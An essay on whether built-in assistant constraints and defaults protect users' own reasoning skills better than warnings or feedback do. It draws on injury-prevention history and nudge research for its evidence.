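# Passive versus active protection against epistemic dependence on AI assistants

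## What passive and active protection mean, and what is to be protected

Passive and active protection are terms from injury prevention. Passive protection works without any action by the person it protects, while active protection works only if that person does something, often every time. AI assistants such as ChatGPT can have safeguards of either kind. For a student practising fractions, an active safeguard could be a teacher's instruction not to ask the assistant for answers. The student has to remember this at every exercise and keep to it when the exercise is hard. With a passive safeguard, the student is told nothing, but the assistant responds to every problem with a hint on how to begin and gives the full answer only if the student then asks for it. Both safeguards are meant to protect the student's ability to add fractions without the assistant.

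Injury researchers have preferred passive protection for more than half a century, but they worked on burns, poisonings and crashes. Losing one's own ability to reason, judge and check is a different kind of harm. Whether passive protection is also preferable for this harm depends on what makes a safeguard passive and what it protects.

### Where the distinction comes from

William Haddon, a physician who became president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, introduced the terms "passive" and "active" protection in the early 1960s and developed them through the 1970s. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) illustrates them with drinking water. Purifying a city's supply is passive and protects everyone who uses the tap, while telling people to boil their water is active and protects only those who do it. Haddon's 1980 retrospective, *Advances in the Epidemiology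 of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, treats the terms as the ends of a scale that runs from measures requiring nothing of individuals to measures requiring a great deal. Haddon thought every public health measure could be placed on this scale.

Most measures fall between fully passive and fully active. Even purified water needs somebody to run the waterworks. Paulson (1981), in *Injury Prevention in Children*, described an active measure as one that needs many people to cooperate on many occasions, and a passive measure as one that needs relatively few people to cooperate on a few occasions. By that standard, polio vaccination is fairly passive because a family acts only a handful of times, while keeping a child away from swimming pools is more active because it takes effort all summer. A classroom feature described in Google's *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in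 the lead* is also fairly passive, because one teacher can lock a whole class's screens to a single AI tool.

The count matters because, according to the National Academies' *Prevention of Injury*, the share of people who adopt a recommended behaviour falls as the behaviour takes more effort and must be repeated more often. In the chapter's example of household poison, selling a substance in amounts too small to kill requires nothing from a parent, a childproof cap requires the parent to put it back on, and advice to lock the cabinet requires a separate act after every use. Runyan and Baker's *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* attributes the decline to the assumptions behind active measures, which are that people know what to do, want to do it, and do it correctly every time. The student given the teacher's instruction has to meet all of those conditions at each exercise.

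"Passive" invites a misreading here, especially among teachers, who use the word for pupils who have stopped thinking. It describes the protection and never the person. The student with the hint-first assistant does more arithmetic than a student who copies answers. What this student escapes is the need to decide, one exercise after another, to be careful. (Clean water protects people who make no effort of any kind, so the likeness is already imperfect.)

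### Five steps, from constraint to warning

For AI assistants the scale divides usefully into five steps. They run from the most passive to the most active.

1. A constraint is a built-in limit that the user cannot switch off. Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, is an example when a school sets it up to coach students rather than hand over answers and students cannot change the setting. The economists Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low studied a coaching set-up of this kind in 18 Tennessee middle schools, as Kentz reports in *Want Students to Think With AI?* (2026).
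2. A default with opt-out is protective behaviour that happens if the user changes nothing, and that the user can turn off. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, built an assistant for fraction exercises that offered only guidance on how to approach a problem, unless the participant explicitly asked for the complete answer. It then always gave it.
3. An opt-in mode protects only users who select it. When ChatGPT's study mode came out in July 2025, a student had to pick it from a menu and parents had no way to lock it on, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*.
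4. Feedback on one's own use tells people how much they have been handing over and leaves the rest to them. After each exercise, some of the participants in the experiment by Maier and colleagues saw a short note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for in the next one.
5. A warning or training reaches people before they start, and they have to recall it and apply it unprompted. Medzerian (2025), in *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning*, reports a University of Southern California study in which most students used tools like ChatGPT as a shortcut unless their professors actively guided them toward more thoughtful use.

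A safeguard's step on this ladder depends on what it requires of the user, whoever delivers it. Feedback is therefore not a passive safeguard, because it does nothing for a person who reads it and carries on as before. This holds even though a designer has to build it into the product and the note arrives whether or not the user wants it.

Other boundaries between the steps are also blurred. A default that gives way to a single typed request is almost no protection for a student in a hurry, and a default that only a parent can turn off is a constraint for the child. How to classify ChatGPT for Teens depends on such details. OpenAI launched it on 18 August 2026 and automatically places users in it if it estimates that they are 13 to 17, according to Weldon's *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens*. That makes the placement passive. Its refusal to do homework, which TechRadar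 praised in *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave*, is a constraint if it holds whatever the teenager types and a default if the teenager can switch it off.

Organisations that try to prevent dependence often combine several measures without ranking them. The checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes a requirement to limit over-reliance and deskilling, which covers software that enforces human participation in high-impact decisions, an interface that discourages hasty approval, guidance on when to question an output, and training on what AI can and cannot do. These measures require very different amounts of effort from employees. An organisation could provide the guidance and training, leave its software unchanged, and have only active protection.

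### Which kind of dependence is harmful

The philosophical case for depending on others is strong. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with beliefs he held without evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He argued that when an expert has evidence for a proposition, a layperson who has none still has good reason to believe it if they have good reason to think the expert has made the necessary inquiry. This holds even if the layperson could never carry out the inquiry, judge its quality or follow its reasoning.

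Hardwig thought that the idea that a responsible person should read up on a matter and decide independently is a romantic ideal that makes people's beliefs worse. There is far more to know than one person can learn, so someone who tried to do this on every subject would end up with crude and untested opinions. Checking up on an expert does not restore independence either, since in practice it means asking other experts.

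*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026), adopts this starting point for AI systems that gather and produce knowledge. Lange (2025) asks when it is rational to defer to an AI that is more accurate than human experts. If the AI is the better judge, Hardwig's reasoning seems to recommend deferring to it as well. Depending on an AI assistant is therefore not harmful in itself, and a safeguard that only reduced people's use of assistants would have no clear value.

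The harm must lie in cases that Hardwig's argument about laypeople who cannot do the expert's work does not cover, such as the student with the fractions, who can do the work or could learn to within weeks. Hardwig also held that a chain of deference must end with someone who has the evidence. A profession whose members can no longer check what their assistants produce is losing the people who fill that role, unless one accepts the assistant in that role. So epistemic dependence, in the sense that calls for protection, means needing an AI assistant for reasoning that one could do, or could have learned to do.

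Even this includes some losses that few people regret. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, are less concerned about the mental arithmetic that people lost to calculators, because the calculator is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. Language models concern them more. The models were not yet reliable across all their uses, and the abilities at stake (critical reasoning, writing, judgment) are connected to one another and to most other decisions a person makes. The argument from reliability weakens as models improve, but the more important argument, from the breadth of these abilities, still holds. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) adds that the danger lies in delegation without structure, where assistants take over evaluating answers and people develop no new practices that keep them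 responsible for it. On that view, people can safely let assistants produce much of their work, provided they keep the ability to check it.

Several neighbouring terms need keeping apart from dependence, because a safeguard can work against one of these problems and leave another untouched.

Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, or when one's own judgment would have done better. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as a failure in a single instance, such as when lawyers filed a court brief with six invented citations. Dependence is a pattern that builds up over time, and either can occur without the other. A good programmer may accept one insecure piece of code on a busy afternoon without losing any skill. A student whose assistant never makes a mistake will never over-rely on it in this sense, but may still not learn fractions. An interface that helps people catch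 wrong answers has therefore not yet been shown to protect their abilities.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now exercises it. Failed skill formation is never acquiring the ability at all. *Questions on AI in education* (2026), from the UW School of Medicine and Public Health, notes that medical educators call this "never-skilling". They also use "mis-skilling" for learning the wrong lessons from flawed tools. Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing people with their own earlier performance, but learners have no meaningful earlier performance, so researchers have to compare them with similar learners who had no assistant. *Brainrot* (2026) expects skills to fade partially and gradually as people practise them less, so an experiment lasting an hour will mostly catch failures to learn.

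Cognitive offloading is handing part of a mental task to an outside aid, such as a shopping list. Maier and colleagues stress that it can free attention for other things and even help people remember new material. It becomes harmful when a learner hands over the work that the task is meant to train. Maier and colleagues call the extreme form "answer offloading", in which the learner requests the complete solution and so gets no practice. Asking how to approach the problem is also offloading, but the learner still gets the practice. An engineer who gives the arithmetic in a cost estimate to an assistant loses little, whereas a ten-year-old who hands over the same arithmetic misses the chance to learn it.

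*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses a wider notion of dependence that groups emotional dependence on chatbots with reliance on them for judgment. This section leaves out emotional dependence because it raises separate problems that hints and study modes do little to address. The same work also describes people who stop supervising an AI agent because it keeps succeeding, although supervision is still their job. This section includes that case because supervising is a form of checking.

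### The claim, and what would count against it

Applied to epistemic dependence, the injury researchers' preference becomes a testable claim that, for equal effort by designers, changes to the assistant preserve users' unaided ability better than requests to users do. Changes to the assistant include constraints and defaults, while requests to users include opt-in modes, feedback, warnings and training. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) offers one reason to take the claim seriously, suggesting that assistants optimised for immediate helpfulness may undermine the long-term capabilities of the people they help. If the problem starts with the assistant's behaviour, that is a natural place to intervene.

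"Unaided ability" means how well people perform once the assistant is taken away. Better performance with the assistant does not always mean better unaided ability. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who practised with the hint-first assistant and no further intervention got 77% of the practice exercises right, against 68% for people who practised alone. On the test that followed, which everyone took without assistance, the first group scored 62% and the second 65%, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of about 140.

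The comparison specifies "equal effort" because an unequal contest proves little. A carefully engineered tutor will probably beat one line of small print under the chat window, and an eight-week course might well beat a sloppy default. There is no agreed unit of effort, but development time and cost are workable stand-ins, and a large difference in either is a reason to discount the result.

Trials in which feedback, warnings or training protect unaided performance at least as well as a constraint or default of similar cost would be the clearest evidence against the claim. Passive safeguards could also fail to protect users. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers demotivated weaker learners and increased their dependence on the system, and other work in which users got around the restrictions because an unrestricted assistant was available elsewhere. A default that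 most users switch off protects about as many people as an opt-in mode. Showing that warnings achieve nothing would not establish the claim, because changing the assistant might achieve nothing either. Haddon gave priority to proven passive measures, and he wanted measures aimed at individuals to be judged, like all others, by how much good they do.

In the same preregistered experiment, with 704 adults, an active safeguard, feedback on people's own use, roughly halved the odds that they would request a complete answer and raised the odds of a correct answer on the unaided test by about half. This looks like a counterexample, but every participant who had an assistant had the hint-first version, so the experiment compared that default with and without feedback. It shows that an active safeguard can add to the effect of a change in the assistant. Finding out which does more alone would require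 giving the feedback to people whose assistant provides complete answers straight away, and comparing their test scores with those of people who had only the hints.

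## What the injury record shows

Injury researchers have seldom directly compared a passive and an active safeguard at equal cost. They studied seat belts, a form of active protection, by running campaigns and checking whether people changed their behaviour, sometimes with a control group. They studied passive measures, which are built into products and buildings, mostly by counting injuries before and after a law took effect. The evidence that persuasion failed is therefore in some ways better than the evidence that passive measures worked.

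### Campaigns for seat belts

In the early 1970s, one American community had a television system with two separate cables, designed for marketing studies. Robertson, Kelley and colleagues (1974), in *A controlled study of the effect of television messages*, used it to test whether television could persuade drivers to wear seat belts. They first compared drivers they had seen wearing belts with drivers who went without, to learn how the two groups differed. Then they showed belt messages on only one cable and found no significant difference in belt use between drivers from the two sets of households. According to Baker and Haddon, professionals had made the messages, the station showed them many times, and a similar national campaign would have cost about seven million dollars.

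The control group makes this strong evidence, but only about one campaign in one place, and there may still be a difference too small to reach significance. Haddon, who was then arguing for passive protection, co-wrote the study. Other researchers got much the same result. Fleischer (1972), in *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety*, sent belt announcements to selected radio and television stations and drew on observations of 22,000 vehicles and 2,000 telephone interviews. The announcements had little effect on belt use or on attitudes to belts. Waller, Li and colleagues (1984), in *Evaluation of the effect of perception of risk messages*, tried short messages about the risk of injury and followed up by telephone. They could not conclude that belt use rose.

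Ignorance does not explain these failures. Lichtenstein, of the Oregon firm Decision Research, and colleagues cited surveys in which most people knew that seat belts prevent injury and death. They found it perplexing that so few motorists wore them. The National Academies chapter describes the same gap between knowledge and behaviour in other settings. Intensive efforts at a well-baby clinic did not stop mothers from leaving knives and matches within reach of small children, and elderly pedestrians whom the police had reprimanded for jaywalking were no less likely to do it again. However, the chapter credits a school education programme with reducing pedestrian injuries among children.

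### Window guards, medicine bottles and water heaters

The steepest drop in injuries followed New York City's rule on window guards, the bars or stops that keep a child from falling out of an open window. Between 1965 and 1969, 201 children in the city died from falls, 123 of them from windows. Toprani, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *New York City's window guard policy*, describe the health department's response, which began in 1972 with a pilot programme in the Bronx that offered free guards and ran advertisements on radio and television. In 1976 the city's Board of Health required the owners of buildings with three or more homes to fit guards wherever young children lived. A guard is passive protection for the child and the parents, because the landlord has to act only once and the family does not have to watch the window.

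Reported falls went from 217 in 1976 to 47 in 1980 and 9 in 2016, and deaths from 24 to 2, according to Crist, who covered the study for Reuters Health. In 2025 there were four falls and no deaths, as New York City (2026) announced on the rule's fiftieth anniversary. (In the introduction to the article, Toprani gives a decrease of 96% between 1978 and 1980. That does not fit Crist's figures of 175 falls in 1977 and 47 in 1980, a drop of 73%, but it does match the drop from 1976 to 2016.)

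These numbers are a time series from one city, with no control group. Falls had already dropped by about 40% during the pilot, when the city combined free guards with advertising, so the guards cannot account for all of the early decline. Air conditioning also spread over the four decades, and more people kept their windows shut. On the other hand, the 1976 rule required health professionals to report window falls, which should have raised the count. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Columbia Study Shows Ethnic Disparities In Injuries Due To Falls From Buildings* makes a rough comparison with the rest of New York State, which had no such law, and attributes the difference in rates to the guards. Even allowing for considerable error, a drop of this size is hard to explain without them.

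The analysis of child-resistant packaging is more careful. In *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, Rodgers (1996) used a regression model of yearly death rates from 1964 to 1992 to estimate how much the packaging had reduced deaths among children under five from swallowing prescription medicine. He estimated that it had lowered the death rate by 45% from 1974 on, saving about 460 lives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996). When the staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) included aspirin, they estimated that about 700 lives had been saved. They had allowed for the general decline in accidental deaths among children and for changes in consumption of these medicines, according to CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*.

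This kind of model is better than a before-and-after count because children's deaths from accidents were falling anyway, but its results still depend on whether the analyst included the right factors. Rodgers worked for the CPSC, just as Toprani worked for the department that ran the window guard programme. The National Academies chapter warned against this arrangement and called for evaluations to be kept separate from the agencies responsible for the measures, since organisations rarely judge their own work objectively.

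Water heaters come closest to a default in software, because the factory chooses a setting and the household can often change it. Water at 60°C can seriously burn a person in as little as three seconds, while at 49°C it takes about nine minutes, according to BMJ Group's *More than US$500 for each emergency care visit*. In 1983 the state of Washington required manufacturers to set new heaters to 49°C. *Tap water burn prevention* (1991) compares homes there in 1977 and 1988. The average temperature at the tap fell from 61°C to 50°C, and the number of children admitted to hospital with tap water burns fell from 5.5 a year in the 1970s to 2.4 a year. Few households turned the heater up after installation.

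Most of the improvement in water temperature seems to have had causes other than the new factory setting. In 1977, about a fifth of homes had water below 54°C. By 1988, the share was 84% in homes with heaters from after the law and 70% in homes with older heaters, which the factory setting did not affect. Education campaigns had been running in the state, and the law also required landlords to turn down the heaters in rented homes. Taken at face value, the new setting added 14 percentage points to a rise of about 50 that had other causes. The lower figure for burns also covers the period from July 1979, four years before the law.

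Elsewhere the results were mixed. *Still too hot* (Shields, McDonald and colleagues, 2013) reports that a similar New York City law had no detectable effect on scalds. The law applied only to apartment buildings constructed or renovated after 1997, so it did not cover most of the city's homes. Ontario limited tap water to 49°C through its building code in 2004. Fewer people then needed outpatient treatment for scalds, but those admitted to hospital stayed as long as before, according to *Hot water scalds* (BMJ, 2013).

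American manufacturers voluntarily agreed to the 49°C setting in 1988. When Shields and colleagues measured the water in 976 Baltimore homes in 2011, 41% had water above that temperature, and 27% had water at 54°C or more. Almost all the heaters dated from after the agreement. The water was safe in 85% of the homes with electric heaters and 55% of those with gas heaters. Adjusting an electric heater takes a licensed professional, whereas a gas heater has a dial that anybody can turn. The researchers suspected that people with small tanks turned the dial up to get enough hot water for everyone's shower.

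If that is right, a default protected people well where changing it was a nuisance, but poorly where they could change it easily and had a reason to. The survey cannot prove this, because the dials were inaccurate, installers rather than residents may have raised the settings, and nobody had checked whether all manufacturers kept to the agreement. Shields and colleagues favoured a valve that mixes cold water into the hot before it reaches the tap. They cite a randomised trial in London in which a thermostatic control system of this sort significantly reduced the number of homes with dangerously hot water. This trial is better evidence than any of the comparisons above, though it measured water temperature rather than burns.

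### Effect per user and share protected

The water heaters show that a passive measure, like a campaign, can miss many of the people it is meant to protect. For both kinds of protection, the proportion of deaths a measure prevents equals its effect on each person it protects multiplied by the share of people it protects. So a strong measure that few people use can do less good than a weak one that reaches everybody.

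Seat belts and air bags are the standard illustration of active and passive protection. A lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 45%, according to *Fatality Reduction by Automatic Occupant Protection in the United States* (Kahane, 1994), a paper from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency still gives that figure in *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). For an air bag without a belt, the usual figure is about 14%. If every car had air bags and nobody wore a belt, the air bags would prevent about 14% of deaths. If no car had air bags and a share *s* of people wore belts, the belts would prevent 45% × *s*. The air bags would prevent more deaths as long as *s* was below 14/45, or about 31%.

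In 1983 only 14% of American drivers wore belts. At that rate belts prevented at most about 6% of deaths, compared with 14% for air bags, so someone who had to choose between the two should have chosen the air bag. In 2025 observers saw belts on 91.3% of front-seat occupants. At that rate belts prevent at most about 41% of deaths, nearly three times the air bag's figure. The belt would clearly be the better choice now, although neither device has changed much in how well it protects the person using it.

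The air bag figure is the less certain of the two. In Kahane's early data, the effect of driver air bags was 35% in purely frontal crashes but only 8% in all crashes, and the 8% was not statistically significant. If 8% were the true value, the break-even point would be 18% rather than 31%, but the comparison would still favor air bags in 1983 and belts today.

The relevant share is belt use among people who have severe crashes, and they wear belts less than other drivers do. Drunk drivers are one example. Kahane estimated this group's belt use from the number of deaths. If belts reduce the risk of death by 45%, then for every 55 belted people who die in crashes, another 45 would have died without their belts. In 1983 about 4% of those killed had been wearing belts. Adding the survivors whom belts had saved puts belt use in potentially fatal crashes at about 7%, half the rate on the road.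 The National Safety Council reports that unrestrained occupants made up 48.4% of deaths in 2024, which implies by the same method that roughly two-thirds of people in potentially fatal crashes were belted.

| | Belt use on the road | Belt use in potentially fatal crashes | Deaths prevented by belts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 14% | 7% | 3% |
| Break-even with a 14% air bag | about 50% | 31% | 14% |
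| 1993, cars with manual belts | 63% | 38% | 17% |
| 2024 | 91% | about 66% | about 30% |

The first and third rows use Kahane's estimates, and the break-even row comes from his formula relating belt use on the road to belt use among the dead. The correction raises the point at which air bags lost their advantage from 31% of drivers on the road wearing belts to about half. Belt use reached that level some time between 1983 and late 1992, when it was 62%. Comparing a passive and an active safeguard by average use makes the active one look better than it is if the people who most need it are the least likely to use it.

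Most drivers now have both seat belts and air bags, so they do not have to choose between them. NHTSA estimates that in 2006 belts saved 15,383 lives in the United States and frontal air bags saved 2,796. Another 5,441 people would have lived if everyone in a fatal crash had worn a belt. Getting the last non-users to buckle up would have saved almost twice as many people as air bags did, but it would have required changing the behaviour of people whom decades of campaigns had failed to persuade.

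### Interlocks, automatic belts and early air bags

Engineers also tried to make people use their belts. In 1972 new American cars had a buzzer and a light that came on when a front-seat occupant was unbelted. According to Baker and Haddon, these had no substantial effect, and most people found ways to get round them. The 1974 models had an interlock that kept the car from starting until the people in front had handled their belts in the correct order. In early results, about half of drivers with an interlock wore belts, compared with a quarter of drivers without one. No belt campaign of the period came close to doubling belt use, but almost half the drivers with an interlock still went unbelted, which the device was designed to prevent.

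Many drivers hated the interlock, which a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could set off. In October 1974, after it had been on the market for about a year, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring it and limited any mandatory buzzer to eight seconds. The interlock combined the weaknesses of passive and active protection. The car imposed it, as with passive protection, so people who wanted to be left alone resented it, yet they still had to put on a belt at every trip to be protected. An air bag requires nothing of the driver on an ordinary day, which may be why it survived politically and the interlock did not. The arithmetic of effect and share leaves out the risk that voters will have a measure removed after a year, which would leave it worth little even if it prevented many deaths in that year.

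Automatic belts were more promising. From the 1987 model year, NHTSA required a growing share of new cars to have automatic protection, and many manufacturers chose belts that moved into place by themselves. In some cars a motor drew the shoulder belt across the occupant when the ignition came on, while in others the belt was attached to the door. Most designs automated only the shoulder belt, and the occupant had to fasten a separate lap belt by hand. Many didn't, because they already felt buckled in with the shoulder belt on. Without the lap belt, a person can slide forward under the shoulder belt in a crash.

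Automatic belts had disappointing results. Kahane compared the risk of death in cars of each type, at 1993 rates of belt use, with the risk in cars with manual belts at the much lower rates of 1983. The four types of automatic belt reduced the risk by between 11% and 19%. Manual belts reduced it by 14%, because more people had learned to fasten them, and air bags combined with manual belts reduced it by 23%. At least one type of automatic belt therefore did no better than the manual belt it replaced. As drivers got into the habit of buckling up, the automatic feature became unnecessary, and manufacturers switched to air bags.

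Early air bags killed children, some in low-speed crashes they would otherwise have survived. Engineers had designed the bags to stop an unbelted man of average size, so the bags had to inflate fast and violently. A small child leaning forward, or a baby in a rear-facing seat, was right next to the bag when it went off. The danger followed from the ideal of passive protection. Because the bag had to work for adults who refused to wear belts, it was more dangerous for children, who had no say. The remedy combined passive and active protection. Manufacturers fitted less forceful bags, and safety officials urged parents to belt children properly and put them in the back seat.

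A failed education campaign usually leaves people as they were, but a passive device acts on everyone, including people it does not suit. The National Academies chapter cautions that education can also do harm, but it does not strike a child directly, as an airbag can. A passive safeguard therefore needs testing on the people least like its intended user before it goes into every product.

### Whether people respond to safety by taking risks

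Economists have raised a more general objection, known as risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that people in safer cars drive faster or less carefully. Safety standards would then save some occupants but kill more pedestrians, and total deaths might hardly fall. In a related argument in 1984, W. Kip Viscusi found no clear reduction in aspirin poisonings from child-resistant caps. He suggested that the caps had lulled parents into leaving medicines lying around, including medicines without such caps, and called this the "lulling effect". Unlike Peltzman's drivers, who know how safe their cars are, these parents overestimate the protection the caps give.

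The 1985 National Academies chapter firmly rejected the objection, on the grounds that federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants and that researchers who observed drivers directly had found no evidence of greater risk-taking. The packaging studies are evidence against part of Viscusi's argument. If carelessness had cancelled out the benefit of the caps, Rodgers would not have found death rates 45% lower for products that had them. The CPSC's estimate also covers aspirin, the case Viscusi examined.

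These replies refute the claim that people offset all the safety they gain by taking more risks. They are weaker against the claim that people offset some of it, or that others are harmed as a result. Fewer deaths among car occupants do not rule out greater harm to pedestrians, and death rates from prescription drugs do not show whether parents became careless with bleach. Kahane's air bag study could not have detected compensation at all. In most cars of the time only the driver had an air bag, so he compared deaths among drivers with deaths among the passengers beside them. A driver who sped because of the air bag would have endangered both, and the ratio would have stayed the same. NHTSA's estimate that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012 builds on measurements of this kind, so it does not settle the dispute either.

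Compensation should also vary with how visible the protection is. A driver seldom thinks about a steering column that gives way in a crash, so has little reason to drive differently. A parent who knows that the bath tap cannot run scalding hot may well stop testing the water. That does no harm at home as long as the valve works, but it might at a grandparent's house, where the tap may have no valve and the child's safety would depend on the habit of testing.

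### How belt use rose

Injury researchers in the 1970s did not foresee how well an active measure could work. In 1983 no American state required adults to wear seat belts. By September 1993, 45 did, and belt use had risen from 14% to 66%. Federal pressure for passive protection helped bring this about. The 1984 rule requiring automatic protection would have lapsed if enough states had passed belt laws, and Kahane credits this choice between automatic protection and belt laws with breaking the political deadlock in the states. By 1989 the public wanted both active and passive protection.

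Americans were also becoming more concerned about health and safety in general during the 1980s, so the laws may not explain the whole increase. The evidence for motorcycle helmet laws is clearer. According to the National Academies chapter, about half of motorcyclists wore helmets where no law required them, and almost all did where a law existed. The chapter lists visibility to the police among the things that make such laws work, and police can easily see whether a rider is wearing a helmet. They can't see whether a parent locks up the bleach after every use, so a law requiring that would be much harder to enforce.

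Stricter enforcement seems to help somewhat. In 35 states and the District of Columbia, the police can stop a driver just for being unbelted. Belt use there was 91.9% in 2025, according to NHTSA. It was 88.7% across the other states, where officers need another reason for the stop or, in New Hampshire, there is no belt law for adults. The margins of error overlap, and the states differ in other ways.

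Advertising did better once a law backed it. The review *Using media to impact health policy-making* describes a before-and-after study of Nevada's "Click It or Ticket" campaign, which combined publicity with police enforcement, and reports a positive effect on compliance. The study cannot separate the effect of the advertisements from that of the tickets, but the contrast with the 1974 television experiment suggests that people respond more readily to a message when they can be fined for ignoring it. NHTSA counts belt use each year just after this campaign, so use in other months may be a little lower than the official figure.

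Reminders have improved since the buzzers of 1972. *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use* (Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of 218 young adults who did not always wear a belt. After six weeks, 41% of those who received automated text messages said they always buckled up, against 20% of the control group. This is the clearest success for persuasion in the belt studies, but it relies on self-reports, and six weeks is a short time to form a habit. The trial also sent repeated messages to people selected because they needed them, whereas the earlier campaigns had broadcast to everyone.

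Laws and reminders have still not persuaded many of the people at greatest risk to wear seat belts. In 2024 fewer than one front-seat occupant in ten was unbelted, yet unrestrained people accounted for almost half of the deaths. This is partly because belts save people who wear them, and partly because teenagers and drunk drivers both crash more and buckle up less, with or without a law, as the National Academies chapter noted in 1985. Air bags protect these people even when they don't buckle up.

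This is the main reason many injury researchers now combine the two kinds of protection. The National Academies chapter ranked automatic protection as most effective, then legal requirements, then persuasion, but it gave each a role. Kahane called automatic protection, belt laws and voluntary belt use a "winning combination", and NHTSA describes air bags together with lap and shoulder belts as the most effective protection available to people in cars. The air bag also depends on the belt to hold the occupant far enough back for it to inflate safely.

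Passive measures also need people to keep them working. Shields and colleagues wanted mixing valves, but they also wanted households to test their water after adjusting the heater. *50 years ago, NYC passed a landmark window guard law* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to residents, some landlords still do not comply. City inspectors issued more than 7,000 violations for missing or badly fitted guards in the year to June 2025. Four children fell from windows that year, and in every case the guard was missing or wrongly installed.

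## Whether the injury case carries over to reasoning

Haddon based his preference for passive protection on the experience of public health agencies in general, and Runyan and Baker thought his method for finding countermeasures would work for almost any public health problem. Extending the preference to AI assistants requires three premises.

1. Holding back from asking for the answer takes self-control, and people tire of self-control.
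2. Knowing about a bias, such as the tendency to trust a fluent answer, does little to remove it.
3. A default reaches everyone who uses the product, including people who would never choose to protect themselves.

If all three hold, they favour changing the assistant over making requests of its users.

### Self-control, knowledge and reach

The popular version of the premise about self-control, that willpower runs down with use, is doubtful. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues tested it in 23 laboratories with about 2,000 people and found almost no effect. But the argument only requires restraint to take some effort each time. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a theory in which self-regulation draws on the same limited attention as the task itself, so the two compete when the task is demanding, as it is for beginners. A student new to fractions would then have to resist the assistant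 just when fractions take up most of their attention. Habit can reduce that effort, though. The review also cites research on home energy reports, whose effect on households faded by only 10 to 20% per year after the reports stopped.

The premise about bias has weaker support. The failed seat belt campaigns are weak evidence for it, because forgetting a belt is hardly a bias. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people with greater cognitive ability are not much less prone to thinking biases, and that nudges work about as well on people who have been told about them. Neither finding concerns people who have been warned about AI. In the fraction experiment, short notes on people's own use changed what they asked for. The premise is therefore more plausible for general warnings that people hear long before they need them than for specific information that arrives between exercises.

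A default at first reaches everyone who uses a product, but a student can change the setting, as households with gas water heaters may have done, or open a different product. How far people go along with defaults is an empirical question that behavioural scientists have debated at length.

### How strong defaults are

Most of the evidence comes from research on nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term in 2008, defined a nudge as a change in how people encounter a choice that predictably alters their behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Defaults and reminder letters are both nudges, but reminder letters help only people who act on them. An average effect across all nudges therefore mixes passive with active protection.

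The best-known average comes from *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022), which combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found that nudges changed behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The paper also found a moderate bias toward positive results. Researchers and journals are less likely to publish a study that finds nothing, so the average of the published studies is too high.

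*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of how this selection works. The overall effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The estimate for nudges that provide information was zero, with strong evidence that they have no average effect. The estimate for nudges that change the structure of a decision, which include defaults, was 0.12, or 0.23 when the analysis kept only the most precise estimate from studies with several. The analysis could not determine whether this group has an average effect. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and found averages between −0.01 and 0.08. It names defaults as one of the few exceptions to the claim in its title.

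Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that such corrections assume a symmetrical spread of true effects around the average. Since 91% of the observed effects are positive, a model centred near zero implies that many nudges backfired and that nobody published the results. If most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, hardly any results need be missing, and the data cannot settle which is true. The post also calculates that, in the model used by Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, the nudges with a positive true effect average 0.26. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the positive half of any spread-out distribution has a positive average. However, the point that nudges vary in their effects is sound, and both teams of critics accept it.

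DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of unpublished studies by obtaining the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural measures for government agencies. In 126 randomised trials with 23 million people, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

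One doubtful study raises the academic average considerably. In it, the organic share of bananas tripled, from 25% to 76%, when shoppers were told that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same. The research blog Data Colada points out that the researchers did not randomly assign shoppers to the two conditions, and that the average drops to 6.4 points without this study. The government figure may also be somewhat too high. In *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found suggestive signs of selective reporting in the government trials. This can happen even when every trial is on record, for instance if analysts choose which outcomes to emphasise.

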